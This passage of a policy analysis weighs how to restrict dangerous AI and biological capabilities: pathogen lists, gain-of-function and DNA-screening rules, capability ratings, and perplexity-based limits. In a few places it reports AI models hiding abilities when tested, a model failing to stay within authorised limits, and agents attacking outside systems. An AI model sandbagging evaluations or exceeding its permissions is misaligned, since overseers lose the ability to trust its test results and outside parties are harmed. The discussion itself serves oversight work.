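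According to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, vetted researchers can have the biological safeguards reduced through a separate, invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program. When Anthropic planned such a programme in June, it intended to leave the cyber safeguards in place for these researchers. That is sensible, since virologists rarely need help with hacking. For other users, Fable 5.1 can pass a biology request to Opus 5, so they may still get an answer, but without the newer model's full ability.

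Whether verification is good enough depends on how often it makes mistakes and how much harm a wrongly admitted attacker could do. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model that finds software flaws, and ten of them are attackers. A check that catches nine in ten attackers and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest applicants would admit one attacker and about 9,500 defenders, and turn away about 500 defenders. That could be an excellent result if the worst an attacker can do is take down a few websites. If a single attacker could kill thousands of people, the developer would need a much stricter check or would have to withhold the capability from everyone.

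An invitation-only programme also tends to favour large, well-known organisations, but much of the world's software depends on volunteers who may have no employer to vouch for them. A developer can partly help by having approved users search the volunteers' code and send them the results, although reports can arrive faster than volunteers can deal with them, as happened under Glasswing. An attacker could also steal an approved user's account.

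Verification also becomes less useful once an open-weight model has the same capabilities. Attackers can download that model and avoid the check, while defenders who want the closed model still have to pass it. A developer should therefore review its access rules whenever a comparable open model appears, and be ready to admit more defenders quickly.

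## Hazards that no list names yet

Officials can rate a pathogen's severity, spread and countermeasures only if they know the pathogen exists. At the 1999 meeting where CDC ranked biological agents, participants left out genetically engineered ones because nobody could predict what they would be like. That was reasonable for deciding which medicines to stockpile, since nobody can stockpile a drug against an unknown disease. The same gap matters more in a control list, because laboratories have no duties under it for an unlisted organism, however dangerous.

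A list of names works well for some hazards. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) points out that nuclear weapons use only two fissile materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can measure how much of each a country holds. Pathogens are far more diverse, they reproduce, and most of them occur in nature. They also mutate, and scientists can modify them or might create new ones, so it is not always clear whether a name on the list still applies.

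A list of named viruses can miss dangerous ones and restrict harmless ones. Suppose a list names virus X but not its harmless relative, virus Y. If a laboratory alters Y until it is as dangerous as X, the list does not cover the result. The list does cover a version of X that a laboratory has weakened so that it cannot cause disease, until an official grants an exclusion.

### Checklists and licences

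Anderson-Samways and Acharya examined this problem in a 2023 study of the Select Agent Program, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They reviewed the literature and interviewed three former CDC officials who had been inspectors for the program, two of whom also checked the finished report. Former inspectors know how inspections work in practice, but three people from the regulator's side are a small sample and probably sympathetic to the program.

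Within each tier of the select agent list, inspectors apply standard checklists. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that checklists suit hazards that people understand and know how to contain. Checklists set clear rules, require less expertise from inspectors, and make even experts less likely to miss a step.

Checklists do much worse with extreme risks that are highly uncertain. According to the study, engineered pathogens are the largest biological risks of this kind, and even specialists disagree about the danger of an organism that nobody has made yet. The program requires special approval for some experiments, such as those that make an agent resistant to drugs, and had prevented about ten such experiments by late 2021. But this requirement applies only to agents already on the list.

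According to the study, Canada in 2023 required a licence for any potentially dangerous work with pathogens, even if the organism was new and engineered. Applicants had to assess the risks of their research, from planning to publication, and explain how they would control them. Canada also set stricter rules for a list of pathogens known to be dangerous.

This is a better design than a list alone, because it places some control on organisms that nobody has named. But the study compares rules, not results, and has no evidence that Canadian laboratories had fewer accidents. A licence also depends on a risk assessment by people who want to do the research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that formal assessment is difficult when uncertainty is very high. For AI, they recommend checklists for known threats and risk assessment for the rest, and suggest that governments may need to slow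 or pause development until assessments become more reliable. AI developers' own safety frameworks have also scored poorly on finding unknown risks.

### Predicting danger from a genetic sequence

In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that experts study whether the government could replace the list of names with a system based on what an organism's genes would make it do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then asked the National Research Council which scientific advances such a system would need.

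The council's 2010 report distinguishes prediction from classification. Prediction means judging from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. Classification means deciding whether a sequence is similar enough to those of a listed agent to count as that agent. The committee concluded that reliable prediction was not yet possible, because an organism's effects depend on interactions among many genes and on the host it infects. Classification was feasible with the technology of the time.

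Classification would clarify the boundary around each listed agent, which would help with mutated or modified versions but not with a new pathogen unrelated to anything on the list, where prediction is most needed.

### Rules about what research might produce

Another approach is to regulate experiments by their expected results. Scientists usually know what an experiment is meant to achieve, even if they don't know exactly what an altered virus will do.

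American policy moved towards this approach in stages. A policy issued in 2024 defined two categories of research. Texas Tech University's *Research Subject to Category 1 Oversight* sets out three conditions that research had to meet to fall into the first. It had to involve an agent on a specified list, which was longer than the select agent list, so work on an unlisted organism could not qualify. Researchers also had to expect one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, and the institution or the funder had to judge that somebody could misuse the results to cause serious harm. The second category covered work that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, whichever pathogen the researchers started with.

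In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and called for a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy. The White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

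The new policy applies to any biological agent, listed or not. It covers research that aims at, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. Most of the outcomes roughly correspond to the criteria for select agents.

| Criterion | Outcomes in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Severity | The agent does more harm, or people, animals or plants become more susceptible to it |
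| Spread | The agent becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate, or it can infect different hosts or tissues |
| Countermeasures | Immunity or vaccines work less well, or the agent resists treatment or evades detection |
| No direct counterpart | Researchers re-create an eradicated or extinct agent |

Officials have therefore kept the criteria while moving away from lists of named organisms, but they now apply the criteria to the change an experiment would make instead of to the organism as it is.

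The federal government no longer funds research that meets this definition. If a project might meet it, a single independent body reviews it before any agency can fund it. A project needs this review if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the outcomes, but not if the outcome is highly unlikely, even if technically possible. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The select agent rules still apply.

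Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, argues that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might produce. He also notes that most of the seven outcomes appeared in a 2004 report that he considers excellent but neglected.

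Other scientists object to the wording. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also reports concern that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

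The objections about wording are the most convincing. A researcher can check a list of names in a minute, but an outcome rule requires a forecast about an experiment that nobody has done. "Non-trivial" has no numerical threshold, and the risk of losing funding for five years gives researchers a strong reason to avoid anything near the boundary. The review body could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons in enough detail for researchers to learn from earlier cases.

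The policy has two other important gaps. Its funding ban does not cover privately funded research, and the government says it would need further legislation to extend the ban that far. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. Otherwise, the rules apply only once somebody proposes to make the organism.

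### Screening DNA orders

To turn a computer design into a physical organism, a person usually needs synthetic DNA, which many laboratories order from commercial suppliers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations began working on ways to prevent misuse after scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from synthetic material, and that these organisations had developed software to screen orders by the mid-2000s.

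Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how a DNA supplier usually screens orders. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

This method treats resemblance as a sign of danger, which generally works for natural sequences because those with the same function often share an ancestor and still look alike. Software that designs new sequences makes resemblance less reliable, since a designed sequence might do the same thing as a natural one without looking much like it. Plagiarism software similarly finds copied sentences more easily than reworded ideas. Gammack's company would benefit from rules that also bound its less careful competitors, but this technical concern doesn't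 depend on that interest.

The obvious remedy is to screen for what a sequence does, but that brings back the prediction problem from 2010. Software has improved since then, but its false alarms are still expensive to investigate. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them dangerous. A resemblance check catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless orders, or about 1,000. A function check catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent, or about 10,000. Staff would have to investigate about 9,000 more harmless orders to find two more dangerous ones. That would be worthwhile if either could start a pandemic, but a company that paid for the extra work could lose business to one that did not.

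The United States has tried to address both the method and the incentive. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, and the May 2025 order called for its revision or replacement. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the federal standard would shift on 13 October from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function, but that the promised guidance had not appeared. On 5 November the White House replaced the framework with a new national policy.

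NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
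- check who their customers are and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NIST will maintain a list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screening tools by trying to defeat them, so a supplier's claim that its software works will no longer be enough. How well the system handles designed sequences will depend on how demanding these tests are. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening tools specifically against sequences designed by AI.

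Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified support. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes the bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to make misuse harder but regrets that it binds only researchers with federal funding. Gronvall points out that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and she would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

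A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*. Such a rule would shift part of the burden of protection from these companies' models to DNA suppliers, but screening works whichever AI model a customer used, as other societal defences do.

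A national law would still not cover suppliers abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and recommends putting screening on the agenda of talks between the two governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that foreign companies will adopt American requirements to keep access to the American market. Market access gives them a reason to screen orders from American customers, but not necessarily orders from elsewhere.

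### Capabilities of biological AI models

Biological AI models are models that learn from large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures, or can work meaningfully with such data. Some can propose new biological designs, so a test that covers only known pathogens could miss what makes these models dangerous.

Pannu and colleagues therefore recommend testing for capabilities instead of knowledge about particular pathogens, starting with those capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They give examples of AI capabilities that correspond to the categories of risky research in the 2024 American policy. For instance, if the policy covered experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, evaluators would test whether a model could help make pathogens in general more transmissible.

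Pannu and colleagues argue mainly that biotechnology increasingly combines parts of different organisms, so the name of the original organism is less informative about the result. A list can also give regulators a false sense of security and make them less alert to new developments. Pannu and colleagues still consider lists useful for controlling physical organisms, for example through export rules.

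A list of capabilities has some of the same weaknesses. It covers more than a list of pathogens, because one capability may apply to many organisms, including unknown ones. But Pannu and colleagues took their categories from dangers that biologists had already recognised, so a new kind of danger could be missing. They describe their examples as illustrative rather than complete. Only one of the examples had been fully achieved and scientifically validated when they published in May 2025, so most of the list was a forecast.

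The capabilities are also too general to test directly, so evaluators need to turn each one into a measurable task and decide in advance what score would be too high. For a model that designs biological sequences, the most convincing test would be to make the design and see whether it works, but that could create the danger the test is meant to prevent. The American government has asked for safer substitute tests. A substitute is useful only if success on it reliably indicates success on the real task, which is difficult to confirm without doing that task.

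Few rules require such tests. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The European AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate models before release, but the commitment doesn't define which capabilities are dangerous.

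### Restricting the training data

Another option is to control the data from which a model could learn a dangerous capability. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
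| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive or evade detection | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance and the strictest security |

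At the two highest levels, researchers would run their software on the data inside a secure computing environment, and reviewers would check the results before anything left that environment. Bloomfield and colleagues would remove restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing then helps public health.

Some evidence supports the link between data and capability. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 improved on those tasks when researchers later trained it further on the kind of data that had been left out. This suggests that one developer's decision to exclude data offers limited protection if others can still obtain it.

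The evidence is weaker for the exact boundaries between levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most sensitive data are measurements of what a virus does, such as how well it spreads, rather than its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral properties from sequences without such measurements. If that approach works well enough, the strictest controls would protect the wrong data.

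Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules for all scientists, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They criticise earlier research policies as too vague for asking scientists whether an outcome is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own levels use the same phrase to describe what a model might learn. They expect the board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. That would make the rules easier to follow but would also bring back a list of names, which the board would have to update as the science changed.

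The proposal covers only new data, which is practical because nobody can recall data that researchers worldwide have already downloaded, but it leaves existing data available for training. The controls would therefore mainly limit capabilities that depend on experiments nobody has done yet, and only if other countries with large biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

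## Whether the criteria can define which AI capabilities to restrict

A control list for AI would name capabilities instead of organisms, and OpenAI's three Tracked Categories already come close to being one. The case for drawing up such a list with the criteria for pathogens depends on five premises:

1. People can tell one capability from another.
2. Evaluators can measure each capability.
3. Experts can rate each capability on severity, spread and countermeasures.
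4. Different experts would give roughly the same ratings.
5. A developer can restrict a listed capability without losing the useful abilities around it.

If all five premises are true, a government or a company can score capabilities much as American officials and their advisers have scored pathogens, and restrict those that score highest. If a premise is true of only some capabilities, the list would work for only some of its entries.

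### Telling capabilities apart

Developers already test and control dangerous abilities separately. For example, Anthropic plans to relax only the biological safeguards for vetted life scientists, which makes sense only if biology and hacking are distinct abilities.

But abilities tend to improve together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that a single component, which they interpret as general capability, explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. It also largely explains the scores on many tests meant to measure safety. This is a reason to expect that a model that gets better at hacking will also get better at biology, but they are still different abilities. Correlated traits can sometimes be changed separately, as when a doctor treats a patient's weight without changing their height.

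Combinations of systems are a harder problem. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum devoted a brief to agents that use biological tools. Suppose a tool can design new proteins but only a trained specialist can operate it, while an agent can operate almost any software but can do little protein design on its own. Neither would help a novice much alone, so evaluators who tested them separately would find nothing to restrict. Together they might let the novice do a specialist's work. With 10 agents and 30 tools there are 300 pairs to test, and each new tool adds another 10.

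Evaluators can deal with much of this if they define a capability by its outcome, such as a novice making a known pathogen, and test a model with the tools an attacker would probably use. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists both chemical weapons and some of their ingredients. The comparison is limited, though, because the ingredients of a dangerous AI capability are skills such as planning and writing code, which nearly every advanced model has. Evaluators can therefore single out dangerous outcomes more easily than the skills that lead to them.

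### Measuring each capability

Measurement works best in cybersecurity, because an attack on a test copy of a system either works or fails. OpenAI, for example, could count how many flaws Astra exploited.

Nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology, so evaluators use substitutes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the resulting evidence on two ways AI might increase biological risk: language models that help with information and planning, and specialised tools that help design harmful agents. It describes the studies as early-stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. It also says the available research suggested that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

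That conclusion about risk is two years old and is weak evidence about current models. Evaluators have also improved their methods since then, most notably with the randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. But the trial supports part of the criticism, because models that scored well on written virology questions did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. The questions evidently measured something other than what novices need for laboratory work.

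Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects them to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that fails a test may then be hiding the ability, so evaluators can be much more confident in adding a capability to a list than in leaving one off.

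### An illustrative rating of four capabilities

The 2022 team managed to rate 73 pathogens, including some that doctors had hardly ever seen. Rating a capability is harder because its severity depends on the scenario, but raters can agree on a scenario in writing before they start. The ratings below are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates. They are for a serious but plausible misuse or accident, without counting the developer's own safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 10, with 10 as the worst.

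| Capability | Severity | Spread | Lack of countermeasures | Sum | Veto on any rating below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices toward biological weapons | 9 | 6 | 7 | 22 | Stays on the list |
| Automating AI research | 9 | 3 | 9 | 21 | Drops out on spread |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 | Stays on the list |
| Mass persuasion | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 | Stays on the list |

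Help with biological weapons rates high on severity because an epidemic could kill millions of people, and there are few defences because a new vaccine takes months. Attacks on software can shut down hospitals, but defenders can patch flaws, if slowly. Automating AI research could speed up every other dangerous capability, and hardly any defences exist outside the companies that do it. It rates low on spread because few organisations own enough computing power to make much use of it.

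Persuasion is the hardest of the four to rate for severity. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are good evidence because giving money is an action, not just a survey answer. This result also suggests evaluators can measure persuasion at least as directly as they can measure help with biology.

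The study does not show how much harm such an ability could do. Suppose a canvasser obtains 10 donations from 1,000 conversations and an AI system obtains 30. The system fails to persuade 970 people, so it is far below OpenAI's 2023 Critical level, which meant persuading almost anyone. But a company can run a million such conversations at once, and at these rates the system would gain 20,000 more donors than canvassers would. Raters could reasonably give persuasion a 4 for severity if they think about one voter, or a 7 if they think about a close election.

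Automating AI research ranks second when the ratings are added together. If any rating below 4 rules a capability out, automating AI research drops off the list, and software flaws and persuasion each move up a place. Dropping it is a mistake, as dropping ricin would be, because one company with a large data centre could automate its research and cause harm without the capability ever spreading. Of the three criteria, only severity can safely be used to rule a capability out here.

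If severity were the only criterion with a veto and the pass mark were 5, persuasion would fail and the other three capabilities would pass, which is close to OpenAI's list of Tracked Categories. This match is not evidence that OpenAI chose correctly, because it would disappear if persuasion scored one point higher.

Spread also separates AI capabilities less clearly than it separates diseases. Diseases differ in whether they pass between people, as smallpox does and anthrax does not, but publishing a model's weights releases all its capabilities at once. The capabilities' ratings for spread differ mainly because using them requires different resources: a data centre for AI research, a laboratory for biology, and very little for persuasion.

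### Whether raters would agree

Suppose a second rater is less worried than the first about AI research and more worried about elections. Four of the second rater's twelve ratings are the same as the first rater's, and the other eight differ by at most three points.

| Capability | Second rater's severity, spread and lack of countermeasures | Second rater's sum | First rater's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
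| Mass persuasion | 7, 9, 8 | 24 | 19 |
| Helping novices toward biological weapons | 9, 4, 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 6, 8, 4 | 18 | 20 |
| Automating AI research | 6, 3, 7 | 16 | 21 |

Persuasion moves from last place to first, and AI research drops from second place to last. With only four capabilities and three criteria, ordinary differences of opinion are enough to reverse the order.

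The survey by Saeri and colleagues suggests that real experts differ too. Developers disagree about persuasion in particular, since Google has defined a capability level for it and OpenAI has not.

People agree more than these examples suggest, however. Developers mostly watch biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and a list only requires people to agree on whether each capability belongs on it. Written definitions for each score, like those the 2022 team used for pathogens, would probably reduce disagreement further. But the developers have borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

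Disagreement matters more when a government can use the list to block a model. The libertarian Cato Institute's article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that officials could use a vague standard to punish companies they dislike. It recommends a threshold that is as clear-cut as possible and gives the example of a draft bill Anthropic had pitched to lawmakers, which defined catastrophic risk with the same figures as California's law.

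A number is better than a word such as "severe" because it leaves officials less discretion, but they still have some. Two officials can agree that 51 deaths is a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a particular model would contribute to one. Cato also wants a judge to hear the case before the government shuts a model down, which would help more with that kind of disagreement.

### Keeping the useful abilities

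Restrictions hinder legitimate users least in biology, because few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses and a developer can give those who do separate access. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers ask the same questions, so developers have turned to verified access.

The other two capabilities are much harder to isolate. Customers in other fields pay for the same skills that let a model automate AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. Persuasion is part of almost any useful conversation about a decision. A doctor who wants a patient to finish a course of antibiotics has to be persuasive, and so does a model that helps write the explanation.

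Developers and lawmakers can restrict how people use a capability. OpenAI limits the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying instead of trying to make them unpersuasive. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Customers could use the same model to write ordinary software during that time.

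This is a sensible way to restrict AI research in particular, because the dangerous use takes place inside a few companies. But it produces a list of forbidden uses, and a regulator can enforce that list only by knowing what people are doing with a model. An outside test of the model would not show whether its developer was already using it to design the next one.

### How a model tends to behave

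Even an accurate list of capabilities would leave out propensity, or how a model tends to behave. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating but held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A capability rating cannot explain the different decisions, since Astra had already reached the highest threshold.

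Propensity and capability both affect how often a model causes harm by itself. Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks a day and, in one out of every 1,000, tries to break into a system it should not touch, which makes 100 attempts a day. If 1 percent of the attempts succeed, it breaks into one system a day, and if half succeed, it breaks into 50. A developer could reduce the 50 break-ins to one either by making the model less capable or by making it attempt break-ins one-fiftieth as often.

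Supporters of a capability list can answer that propensity is too changeable to regulate. Instructions and further training can alter how a model behaves, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Anyone who steals the weights can also retrain the model to be as aggressive as they like. These are good reasons to ignore propensity when guarding against misuse by people. They do not apply to harm that a model causes while working for an honest company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. To prevent that kind of harm, a developer has to test behaviour despite the difficulties, and can at most use a list of capabilities to decide which models to test most carefully.

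### Perplexity as a measure of general ability

Several of these problems would disappear if developers set limits on general ability instead of listing dangerous abilities one by one. Pachocki proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay of 22 November 2026, with perplexity as the main measure.

A language model is trained to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability, and perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a text continues with three tokens to which a model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of the three is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64:

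perplexity = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely choices each time. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

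OpenAI measures its models on text that it keeps out of their training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that this text is a fixed sample of the company's own code. The table shows the scores that Pachocki linked to particular abilities. The third column is calculated assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
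|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One of these later models | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |

Pachocki expects more new abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a general limit. A list covers only the dangers people have thought of, whereas a limit on general ability could make developers stop and investigate before an unlisted danger appears. Perplexity also has an advantage over thresholds on training computation, because it reflects progress from more efficient methods.

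The evidence that perplexity drives these abilities is weaker than the table suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that perplexity scores and mathematical ability improved together, but points out that nearly everything else about the models was improving too. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the prediction stage, including on step-by-step reasoning. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

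Pachocki acknowledges this weakness in a list of problems with the measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. The list also includes an unknown floor. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, and so does going from 0.70 to 0.65. Smaller and smaller steps could therefore bring equally large gains in ability, and evenly spaced limits would allow a larger gain with each step.

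A limit could instead use an index of benchmark scores, which does reflect training in reasoning. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and its o3 scored about 147 seven months later. But the 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, and the leading score currently rises by those five points in about four months. An index this imprecise could show that models were approaching a limit, but two evaluators might disagree for months about whether a model had crossed it.

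### Comparing laboratories

Perplexity is a poor basis for a common limit if companies cannot compare their scores. Each company divides text into tokens in its own way, and the score is an average per token. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, giving each a total log-perplexity of 8. If one company's method divides the passage into ten tokens and another's divides it into eight, their models score 0.8 and 1.0, although both predicted the passage equally well.

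Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft and OpenAI happen to divide text into tokens in the same way, so their models can be compared on the same text. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

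Outsiders cannot yet check OpenAI's numbers because the test text is private, according to TechCrunch's reporting as summarised by the Greek technology site InfoCom. Publishing the text would let outsiders check the numbers, but companies could then train on it. Even if the text stays secret, the choice of text affects the scores. A model that had seen a lot of similar code would score better than an equally able model trained mostly on books.

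A perplexity limit would also give a company that wanted to keep training a reason to score badly, for instance by leaving the kind of text the test contains out of its training data. A regulator would need several tests on different material, and would have to keep changing them.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds a simpler objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. This objection matters less for safety than for customers, because a model can be dangerous without being right about everything.

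### The proposals of 30 November

OpenAI's leaders turned Pachocki's idea into a company position eight days later. OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which partly answers the objection that perplexity misses advances in reasoning.

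OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. This is sensible because it adds a check on behaviour to a limit based on ability. OpenAI's reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, which fits its finding that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. But neither text gives a number for the first threshold. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay also does not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

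A general limit would also delay benefits that a list would not. OpenAI credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. A company that stopped at a perplexity limit would postpone those benefits along with the dangers, even if the only unsolved problem were in cybersecurity, though the limit would be temporary if research on monitoring succeeds.

Amodei published his legislative proposals on the same day, a few hours before OpenAI. They differ from OpenAI's mainly in relying on the government. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe five rules:

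- companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release;
- government agencies or licensed organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's;
- companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones;
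- the government could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

The tests would concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. In June, Amodei had also named automated AI research as a subject for testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That research now seems to have a rule of its own in the waiting period. His plan therefore combines a short list of dangerous areas, a restriction on one use and a limit on overall pace.

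The embedded evaluators would make the restriction on use easier to enforce, because they could see what a company was doing with its unreleased models. Hot Air objects that evaluators would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic and its investors. Whether or not that is true of particular organisations, a law would need strict rules on who may pay and appoint the evaluators.

What evaluators could learn depends on the length of the wait. Sixty to 90 days would be just enough for an eight-week laboratory trial if everything else were ready. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which leaves time for little more than tests on computers. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

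The rule on overall pace depends on a measure that Amodei has not supplied. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic would rather evaluate particular capabilities than measure perplexity but has not named a concrete alternative. OpenAI has proposed a measure but, as InfoCom points out, has not said how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have.

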